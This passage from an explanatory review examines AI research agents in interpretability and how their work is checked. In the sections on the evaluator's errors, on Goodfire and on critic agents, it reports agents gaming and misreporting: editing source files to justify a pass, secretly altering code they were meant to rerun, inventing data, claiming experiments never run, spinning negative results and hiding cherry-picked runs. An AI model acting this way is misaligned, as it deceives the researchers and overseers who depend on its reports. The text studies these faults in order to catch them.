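All 20 of the agent's projects failed the item on uncertainty, compared with 4 of the 10 human projects. But people and the agent did about equally well over the whole checklist. The human projects passed 78.9% of items, the agent's replications 75.0% and its open-ended projects 75.7%. All the generalizability failures were in human projects, which often include code written for one kind of network.

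In the Mary-and-John replication, the agent reported that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, but the circuit it found kept −4.2% of the network's normal preference for the right name, meaning that the circuit slightly favored the wrong name on average. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent may have remembered the published conclusion. In a project on how a model handles unanswerable questions, removing the supposedly important circuit did 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components.

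### Agreement with human reviewers

Three of the paper's authors audited the same projects with the same checklist, one person per project. MechEvalAgent agreed with them on 86.4% of items for the replications and 80.5% for each of the other two groups. Agreement rose to 89.4% overall when an item counted as failed only if at least two of the three runs failed it.

These rates are less impressive than they look, because most items passed. The human reviewers found 87 issues. If each issue is one failed item, they passed roughly 85% of the items, so an evaluator that passed everything would have agreed with them about 85% of the time.

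MechEvalAgent found 67 of those 87 issues and reported 51 others that the human reviewers had missed. In a replication about acronyms, the research agent measured how well the circuit worked and reported a correlation of 0.66. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 and traced the difference to an undisclosed limit in the code, which used only the first 20 examples. The human reviewer had found nothing wrong. The correlation was higher on the full data, so the choice of examples had not inflated the research agent's result.

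Some of the 51 issues are much less serious. MechEvalAgent and the reviewers agreed about whether the code was redundant on only 30% to 40% of projects, mainly because MechEvalAgent objected when the research agent copied a block of code for each new input. They therefore disagreed on about 18 to 21 of the 30 projects, so redundant code may account for many of the 51 issues. The reviewers rated MechEvalAgent's findings above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they were rating their own system. Outside reviewers would have to check the 51 issues to find out how many are real problems.

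Human reviewers found another 20 issues that MechEvalAgent missed. In a project on multilingual instructions, for example, the report gave a neuron's contribution to the full task as +0.13, but that number came from the translation task alone. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found this kind of misattribution to be common. The human reviewers also made mistakes. One criticized the research agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without a reason, although the code switched only if the first model failed to load.

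Bai and colleagues also tested a version of the evaluator that could read only the final report and another that could read the code but not run it. Agreement with the reviewers fell to about 45% on average. Both versions marked too many items as failures, so an evaluator that can't run the code may raise false alarms as well as miss faults.

### The evaluator's own errors

MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code. In early runs it sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, although its prompt forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and used version control to detect changes. They report that stricter prompts nearly eliminated the edits.

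Other errors were harder to prevent. MechEvalAgent tended to avoid negative verdicts and to pass an item when the wording left room for doubt. When it had to rerun an exact copy of the code, it sometimes ran only selected functions or changed the copy without saying so. It also marked some corrections as redundant, even though the checklist exempts corrections and the agent acknowledged in its explanation that the new code fixed an error.

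For some projects, it tested generalizability only by checking whether the early layers of a new model had broadly the same function, which the human reviewers considered too shallow.

### Checking as the bottleneck

In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a talk about an earlier version of MechEvalAgent, Chenhao Tan called interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents. Most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and interventions can test many of the claims. Tan, who co-wrote the MechEvalAgent paper, argued that the bottleneck had therefore moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them.

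One of Tan's examples is an agent that claimed to have validated a circuit without running an experiment. Its code only checked whether a component was on the list of components the agent had started with. Other agents claimed to have removed components and measured the effect, but their code did neither. Tan concluded that automation will not advance interpretability until researchers can automate some of the evaluation, but acknowledged that they do not yet know how to evaluate the evaluator.

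The time human reviewers spent supports his argument. They averaged 1.0 hour on a replication, 2.3 hours on an open-ended project and 3.35 hours on a human's project. MechEvalAgent usually took under 30 minutes on an agent's project and about an hour on a human's.

At that rate of checking, agents can produce work faster than people can review it. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, offers a research agent called Silico for $1,000 a month. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* (2026), an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, the price covers five to ten autonomous experiments a week. If each experiment took as long to check as one of the open-ended projects, a subscriber would spend 12 to 23 hours a week checking them.

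### Goodfire's account of daily use

Before Goodfire sold the agent, it published *You and Your Research Agent* (2025), in which Mark Bissell, Michael Byun and Balsam report on several months of using agents for interpretability research. Their main practical advice is to give an agent a notebook, a coding environment that keeps a large model loaded between steps. An agent that runs separate scripts may wait minutes for the model to load, hit a trivial error and have to start again. Bai and colleagues built both their research agent and MechEvalAgent with Scribe, Goodfire's notebook tool.

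In an early test, Goodfire gave its agent an SAE for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, along with the genome of the bacterium *E. coli* and some example code. Goodfire asked the agent to find interesting features related to known biological concepts. The agent found several, including feature 2812, which is active on regions that contain ribosomal RNA, part of the machinery that cells use to make proteins.

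Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported that feature in their paper on Evo 2. The test therefore shows that the agent, with little guidance, could reach a result experts thought worth publishing. Goodfire does not rule out that the underlying language model had been trained on the paper, which gives the feature's number. It also does not report how often other runs failed, or how many of the agent's other features turned out to be valid.

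Goodfire also argues that agents benefit from knowing many fields. In its example, Evo 2 seems to behave differently when it encounters the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA. A machine-learning specialist might see three arbitrary triplets, but an agent would recognize them as stop codons, which mark where a protein ends. Any biologist would recognize them too, so the advantage is most plausible for a small team without one. Goodfire offers the case as an illustration and gives no record of an agent making the connection.

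### Running several agents on one question

Goodfire often finds it worthwhile to give several agents the same research question. The agents tend to try different approaches, and one useful result can justify the cost of running them all. Goodfire also treats agreement between them as a form of replication. Software developers, by contrast, gain little from having five agents write the same feature.

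Both benefits depend on good checking. If each of ten independent runs has a 5% chance of producing a false discovery, the chance that at least one will do so is about 40%. Agreement between agents is weaker evidence when they share a language model. Eulig's three agents worked separately, yet all chose the same faulty measure and gave the same wrong explanation for it. MechEvalAgent's replications have this weakness too, because they use another session of the same model.

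Goodfire considers a backlog of unchecked experiments less harmful than a backlog of unchecked software, because researchers can work on related questions in the meantime. But it also reports that researchers often launch a batch of follow-up experiments right after a first success. If nobody has checked that first result, an error in it could undermine the whole batch.

### Invented data, favourable spin and false discoveries

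Goodfire found its agents biased towards optimism and describes three recurring faults.

The first fault is *shortcutting*. An agent that could not download a dataset might generate artificial data and plot the trend it expected to find. The second, which Goodfire calls *p-hacking*, is presenting a negative result in a favourable light. One agent described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal". F1 measures a classifier's accuracy from 0 to 1, and random guessing also gives about 0.5 when half the cases are positive. An agent might also highlight the one input in a hundred that worked. The third is *"eureka"-ing*, or mistaking a bug for a discovery, for example by accepting 100% accuracy from a broken test.

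Goodfire gives no rates for these faults and expects many of them to disappear as language models improve, but they persisted in 2026. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which examines agents on 100 research tasks, lists invented results, selective reporting and bugs mistaken for breakthroughs among their failures. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also describe a 2026 case study, InnovationEval, in which agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents barely disclosed this, and little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluators corrected for the selection.

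*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gives more favourable evidence. It followed agents through two AI research projects, and its reviewers read the raw logs and all the code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results, although 7 of 11 people asked had expected them to cherry-pick. Some collaborators thought the agents settled on a negative result too early, which can be a way to avoid difficult work.

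Estimates of how often agents invent data are hard to compare. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which about 80% of the inspected cases had fabricated or invalid results, but that figure includes honest errors as well as invented data. In the benchmark they reanalysed, agents almost never failed the checks for overt cheating, such as hard-coding values.

Goodfire sells research agents, so the successes it reports are weaker evidence than the faults it lists. It chose which successes to publish, and it has little reason to exaggerate how often agents mislead their users. In the 2026 interview, Balsam said agents had made Goodfire's research much faster and users considered Silico's research judgment better than that of other tools. He also said he hoped to find more quantitative ways to show the difference.

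### Critic agents

Goodfire uses a second language model to look for these faults. One kind of *critic agent* reviews an experiment after it ends. Another monitors the experiment as it runs and intervenes if it detects the agent attempting a shortcut. The third is a model from a different company that a researcher consults about an ongoing session. Goodfire shows a case in which GPT-5 found an error in Claude Sonnet 4's code, but it doesn't report how many errors its critics catch or miss, or how often they object to sound work.

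MechEvalAgent's score of 67 out of 87 issues is the best available measure of how well a critic performs on interpretability research. Bai and colleagues did not send its criticisms back to the research agent, so their study doesn't show whether a critic improves the research.

Evidence from other fields suggests that the design of the critic matters. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared a language-model verifier with a simple program that matches each number to the run it describes. The language model confirmed more of the properly supported numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. The program certified only 23% of the claims, and human annotators judged 78 of the 85 it certified to be properly supported. Most of the claims it did not certify were also sound, so a failed check was a reason to look further, not evidence of misconduct. In a sample of 30 papers, a second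 language model with different software passed twice as many as the original judge.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that automated reviewers overpraise papers written by language models and penalize statements that point out risks. It also describes EviBound, a study in which an agent guided only by its prompt claimed success on eight tasks, none of which passed verification. Claims matched verified results only after the researchers built mandatory checks into the system.

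Asking an agent to criticize its own work may make it claim less. Eulig gave five agents a fixed procedure that included challenging their conclusions, and none defended a false explanation. But four of the five chose measures such as a simple photon count and gave no physical explanation for them, so Eulig's scoring had no explanation to count as false. More specific checks worked better. Testing a claim under one new condition exposed the explanations that agents had extended too far, and recalculating the correct measure from the agent's own data exposed the rest. The recalculation requires someone to already know the correct measure, which nobody would if an agent had found a new mechanism.

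## Whether agents propose mechanisms that people would not

An agent's hypothesis can surprise the researcher who reads it even if it was published years ago. The claim that agents find things humans would miss can mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

- **New to one researcher.** The agent proposes a mechanism that the person using it would have missed. To show this, the researcher could write down every hypothesis they can think of before the agent starts.
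- **New to the field.** Nobody has proposed the mechanism before. To show this, people who know the subject have to search the literature, including work that uses other names for the same idea. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists restating a known idea as novel among the weaknesses of language models.
- **Hard for people to conceive.** People with the same data, tools and time would rarely or never propose the mechanism. To show this, researchers need a comparison group of experts.

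All three also require an intervention that confirms the mechanism, since a wrong idea can easily be original.

Most features in a large SAE have no human-written description, so almost any correct label is new in a trivial sense. Finding a new kind of mechanism would be a stronger result, and people have done this. In 2022, Wang and colleagues unexpectedly found backup heads in GPT-2 small, and researchers described copy suppression a year later.

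The comparison group would have to be large to support the claim that people could not readily conceive of a mechanism. Suppose 20 experts study a network and none of them proposes the agent's mechanism. Even if each expert had a 14% chance of proposing it, all 20 would miss it about one time in 20. To rule out a 2% chance by the same standard, about 150 experts would have to try and fail. The comparison also has to count attempts, because an agent that ran 1,000 times had far more chances than 20 experts who each tried once.

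### What more runs can find

If an agent has a 2% chance of proposing the true mechanism in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it proposes the mechanism at least once in 100 runs is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Getting a rare idea would then depend mostly on paying for enough runs.

But the 2% could also be an average over very different models. If 10% of models propose the mechanism in 20% of their runs and the rest never propose it, a single run still succeeds 2% of the time, but repeating it helps much less.

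| Runs | Every run has an independent 2% chance | One model, which may never propose the idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 10% |

Extra runs help only if the model is able to propose the idea. Using several models could help more. Ten runs from each of ten models would succeed about 61% of the time, as long as the models' blind spots are unrelated. If all ten were trained on similar text and miss the same ideas, using several would not help.

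Someone also has to identify which proposals are true. In the independent case, 100 runs produce on average about two true proposals and 98 false ones. A test that passes 5% of false proposals would accept about five of those 98, so it would accept more false proposals than true ones.

Better testing can't supply a hypothesis the agent never proposed. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) presents a method in which a language model first lists candidate causal graphs, which are diagrams of what affects what. A separate program then picks yes-or-no questions about interventions to distinguish the candidates. The language model answers them, and the program gives more weight to the graphs that predicted the answers. The method can return only a graph from the original list. If the right one is missing, the program will still favour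 whichever wrong graph fits the answers best, even if it asks more questions.

### How varied language models' ideas are

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) measured how often a language-model agent repeated ideas. The agent wrote 4,000 short research ideas on each of several topics in language processing. The researchers converted each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted the idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8. Only 200 of the 4,000 were not duplicates. The share of new ideas fell as the agent continued, so more runs would mostly have produced repeats.

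Reviewers still rated the agent's ideas as more novel than those of human experts, with average scores of 5.64 and 4.84. The 49 experts placed their submissions at about the top 43% of their own past ideas, so the agent's ideas were compared with typical human ideas rather than the best ones. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes a later study in which researchers carried out both the agent's and the experts' ideas, and ideas that had seemed highly novel did not hold up. The survey also notes that rating ideas one at a time can't detect that the whole pool is shrinking.

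In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for repetition within and across models by collecting 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

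These figures look less extreme with a better baseline. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be much closer. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with the 61.2% that Jiang and colleagues had reported in a test meant to increase variety. Some repetition therefore remains, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

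Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled what each of 750 metaphors compared time to, and a river appeared in 80.5% of them. The rest included pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers, so the models could produce unusual ideas. Many of these unusual comparisons came from a few models that answered with a list, and 26 of the 37 distinct comparisons never appeared in an answer that gave only one metaphor. Haklay's interpretability agent, which lists several rival hypotheses at once, may therefore produce ideas that HYVE would miss by working on one at a time.

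Prompts that ask for originality seem to change the wording more than the ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of the spread of the answers' embeddings more than tripled, from 13.8 to 44.8. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change small enough to be chance. *IDEAFix* (2026) also finds that prompting can make individual ideas rarer while models' ideas as a whole stay within a shared range and lean strongly towards digital technology.

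The closest of these results to interpretability comes from *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), in which 12 models read scientific papers and proposed hypotheses to extend the work. In one dataset, ten hypotheses from a single model had an effective number of 2.9, meaning they were about as varied as 2.9 completely different hypotheses. Ten hypotheses from ten different models had an effective number of only 3.6. If ten runs count as roughly 3.6 independent ones, an idea with a 2% chance of appearing in each run would have about a 7% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 18% if all ten runs were independent. The effective number depends on how the embeddings measure similarity, so it may understate the real variety.

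None of these figures shows that people would do better. "Time is a river" is one of the oldest human metaphors, and people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) compares AI theories with those of human scientists. The scientists' theories were more varied and included a long tail of unusual ones, while the AI theories clustered around a common core and lacked outliers. A mechanism unlike the known ones would probably be among the unusual theories.

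### From general ideas to mechanisms

These studies did not ask for mechanisms inside neural networks, and there are reasons to expect both more and less variety there.

Descriptions of two rival mechanisms can have almost the same embedding. "This head copies the first name" and "this head copies the second name" differ by one word, but they predict different outputs when an experimenter swaps the names. In the three-number example, the hypotheses *a* + *b* and *b* + *c* would also have similar embeddings, but one predicts an output of 12 and the other 13. Counting the distinct predictions that hypotheses make under the same interventions would measure variety better.

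Agreement is also less worrying when a question has a right answer. Ten agents may all describe an attention head as a name mover because it is one, a reason that doesn't apply when ten people all compare time to a river. Interpretability agents also see experimental results, so two agents that start with the same guess about different heads should end up with different explanations.

Researchers have explained few circuits in detail, so a language model has few examples to draw on. An agent that starts from an informed guess, as Claude could for entity tracking, might interpret unfamiliar results as a version of something familiar. A narrow set of first guesses could therefore limit the final explanation unless the agent responds well to evidence.

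### Following evidence in hidden causal systems

Two benchmarks from 2026 test how agents investigate systems whose workings they can't know in advance. The systems are simulations with named variables, not neural networks.

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent records of a crystal's properties, such as temperature and radiation, and its resonance frequency. Hidden equations determine how the properties affect each other and the frequency. The agent can change some properties of one crystal and observe how the rest change. It must then predict the frequency of a second crystal that follows the same equations, and state which property affects which. The benchmark draws the causal graph at random each time, so the agent can't rely on physics it has learned.

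| GPT-5.2, systems with six variables | Correct predictions | Causal links recovered (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | 92% | 0.47 |
| Records and the agent's own interventions | 80% | 0.80 |

With records alone, the agent usually predicted the frequency correctly but got much of the causal graph wrong. The prediction requires only the equation for frequency, so an agent can learn how temperature and radiation affect frequency without learning whether radiation also affects temperature.

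The agents also stopped too early, leaving about half of their permitted interventions unused whether they succeeded or failed. When a run failed, the agent's final hypothesis usually conflicted with data it had already collected. Yang and colleagues then had the agent check its hypothesis against those data before answering, which raised accuracy on four-variable systems from 48% to 60%. If both figures come from the same 50 systems, that is six more correct answers, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

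*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests expectations more directly. In the harder part of its benchmark, the agent has to repair a failing system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre. The system has about 25 controls with realistic names but randomly assigned causal roles, so a control that would matter in a real greenhouse may do nothing in the benchmark. The agent can run 15 experiments before recommending a fix and explaining the cause.

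GPT-6 Astra did best, with both the fix and the explanation correct in 43% of cases, compared with 32% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% for Claude Opus 5.5. Several models scored close to zero. Across all 12 models, only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation.

In one type of system, called a confounded reversal, the correlation in the records is the opposite of the true effect. For instance, growers might add more of a nutrient to plants that are already failing, so the records would link the nutrient to low yields even though adding it helps. To find the fix, the agent has to try the opposite of what the records suggest. The next table compares these systems with the average for the five other single-cause types.

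| Model | Other single-cause systems fixed | Reversed systems fixed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57% | 38% |

All three models did worse when the records were misleading, though they still fixed a fair share of these systems. Claude's figure for reversed systems comes from 60 different systems, but the GPT-6 figures are much less certain because they come from only six systems with three runs each.

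This comparison tests expectations that come from misleading data. It can't show how much harm background knowledge does, because the benchmark has no version in which that knowledge is reliable. One clue is that a simple script with no knowledge of greenhouses fixed 51% of the systems, almost as many as the best agent, Astra, which fixed 53%. The script ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and tested them in that order.

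No model fixed more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes. The agents rarely recommended a fix for both causes. SAIA had the same difficulty with image models that relied on either of two attributes.

Some agents may hardly use their experimental results. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study of gene and molecule experiments in which shuffling the results made little difference to what language-model agents did. Haklay's agent responded to heavily shuffled results, so this isn't true of every agent or task.

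Both benchmarks list the variables and specify which ones the agent can change, and *CausaLab* also provides the form of the equations. The agent can always state the right answer in the terms it has been given. Real neural networks are harder because the agent may first have to work out what the variables are. These results therefore show how well agents choose among explanations they can already express, but they don't test whether agents can invent a new kind of explanation.

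### The case for widening the search

Agents may occasionally propose a good idea even if their ideas are narrow on average, and they have some advantages over an individual researcher. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes breadth as the main strength of language models, because they can connect distant literatures and translate between the vocabularies of different fields. Goodfire's example of stop codons in Evo 2 illustrates this strength in interpretability.

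Agents can also test ideas that a person would skip. A researcher may think of ten explanations for a component and have time to test only the two most likely. With HYVE's best two models, the experiments cost less than a dollar per component. An agent could make a discovery by testing the other eight, without proposing any explanation of its own.

Sometimes an agent can get the idea from the data. DAFI found that a feature responding to "progress" promotes "whilst", which anyone would be unlikely to guess in advance. To find this, an agent only has to run the right measurements and report the results, even if they seem odd.

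*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes an agent going beyond what its user knew. The author, a researcher in the MATS mentoring programme for AI safety, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a benchmark for SAEs and left it running overnight. The benchmark uses artificial data with about 16,000 known features, so it can measure how accurately an SAE detects them. Claude repeatedly chose an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the result. The F1 score rose from 0.88 to 0.95 by morning. Within another day, with some suggestions from the researcher, it reached 0.97, the same as a simple classifier trained on the correct answers.

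One of Claude's improvements to the sparse autoencoder (SAE) came from a 2010 paper on an algorithm called LISTA. An ordinary SAE estimates which features are active in a single step. Claude's version also measures how well those features reproduce the original activity and uses the error to correct the first estimate. The researcher had never heard of LISTA and wrote that they would not have come up with the idea.

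That is good evidence that the idea was new to one researcher, but it was not new to the field. The researcher thought it would probably be obvious to an expert in both SAEs and similar older methods. A commenter on the post pointed out that people working on SAEs were already using related algorithms in 2024. Claude's exact version may still have been new.

LISTA is also a way to build a better tool, not a hypothesis about how a trained network works. Its value as a tool is uncertain because, when the researcher tried Claude's version on SAEs for real language models, the original setting seemed to break them and the effect of weaker settings was hard to tell from noise. The researcher acknowledges that Claude may have adapted its methods too closely to one artificial dataset.

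The post lists five improvements and credits Claude with two. Two more were already options in the researcher's code, and the last was the researcher's own idea. Claude tended to keep building on the first things that worked and needed encouragement to try something completely different. In one case, a bug kept an experiment from testing anything, but Claude concluded that the idea had failed. An agent that makes this mistake could find an unusual idea and then wrongly discard it.

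### A search without verbal hypotheses

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends using different search procedures to get hypotheses that really differ. One option is to search a network without a language model, so that familiar descriptions can't limit the search.

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a small program by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, to find circuits in GPT-2 small. The program works with the connections between the network's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. There are about 32,000 of these, and a standard method first narrows them to the 3,000 that seem most important for the behaviour. The program then removes connections, singly or in groups, and sees after each cut how well the remaining circuit reproduces the full network's predictions:

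faithfulness = 1 − KL / KL_cut

KL measures how far the circuit's next-word probabilities are from the full network's, and KL_cut is the same distance with every connection removed. A perfect match scores 1. The reward is higher for smaller circuits, with a heavy penalty if faithfulness falls below a target.

Khadka trained the program on 12 tasks, including versions of the Mary-and-John task, and then tried it on seven new ones. People had already published a total of 44 important components for six of the seven, and the program's circuits contained 42 of them. The circuits' size made this easier, because they had between 480 and 1,175 connections and could include many other components too. The controls were stronger evidence, because removing a circuit from the network destroyed the behaviour and random circuits of the same size did not reproduce it.

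The seventh task was naming a country's capital, for which nobody had published a circuit of this kind. After some further training, the program found one with 650 connections and a faithfulness of 0.89. People had not identified this set of connections before, so the result was new in a limited sense.

But the circuit doesn't explain how the network finds the capital. One head might recognize "France", another might retrieve "Paris", and a third might prepare the network to name a city. The list of connections would be the same if these roles were different. The circuit predicts that cutting it will damage the answer, but not whether the answer will change to "Rome" if an experimenter replaces one head's activity on "France" with its activity on "Italy". A hypothesis about the mechanism has to predict this. Khadka states that the method automates the search for a circuit and leaves the interpretation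 of its components to others.

A circuit of the same size chosen using only the standard importance scores would have left out between 30% and 50% of the connections the search kept. Removing those connections reduced faithfulness on nine of the ten tasks that Khadka checked. But an older search method, ACDC, found smaller circuits on nine of ten tasks, so reinforcement learning wasn't necessary to find a compact circuit.

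A search like this could direct an interpretability agent to parts of a network that nobody has studied. The agent would then have to explain what those parts do, and its explanation would still depend on what a language model can propose.

### The closest cases to a new mechanism

These studies document no discovery by an interpretability agent that was new to the field, explained a mechanism, and held up in later tests. Several results meet some of these criteria.

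| Result | What is missing |
|---|---|
| SAIA reported undocumented biases in CLIP and YOLOv8 | It did not identify the components that cause them |
| HYVE, running on Claude, worked out that a head in Llama-3-8B was a backup | The researchers already knew this |
| Haklay's agent disagreed with published labels for entity-tracking heads | Checks supported its doubts but did not confirm its own descriptions |
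| DAFI found unexpected pairs such as "progress" and "whilst" | It is not known why the network links them |
| MechRL found a circuit for naming capitals | It gives no role to any component |

The DAFI result is probably the closest example of an agent proposing a mechanism that people would not, because the agent described an effect that people would be unlikely to predict and its description passed a test. But the finding concerns one feature, and a person who ran the same measurements would have seen the same words.

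This lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that agents can't find new mechanisms. Few of the studies gave them a fair chance, because most of the tests score explanations on how well they match a known answer or predict a feature's activity. An agent that proposed a new mechanism in one of these studies could have received a low score for it.
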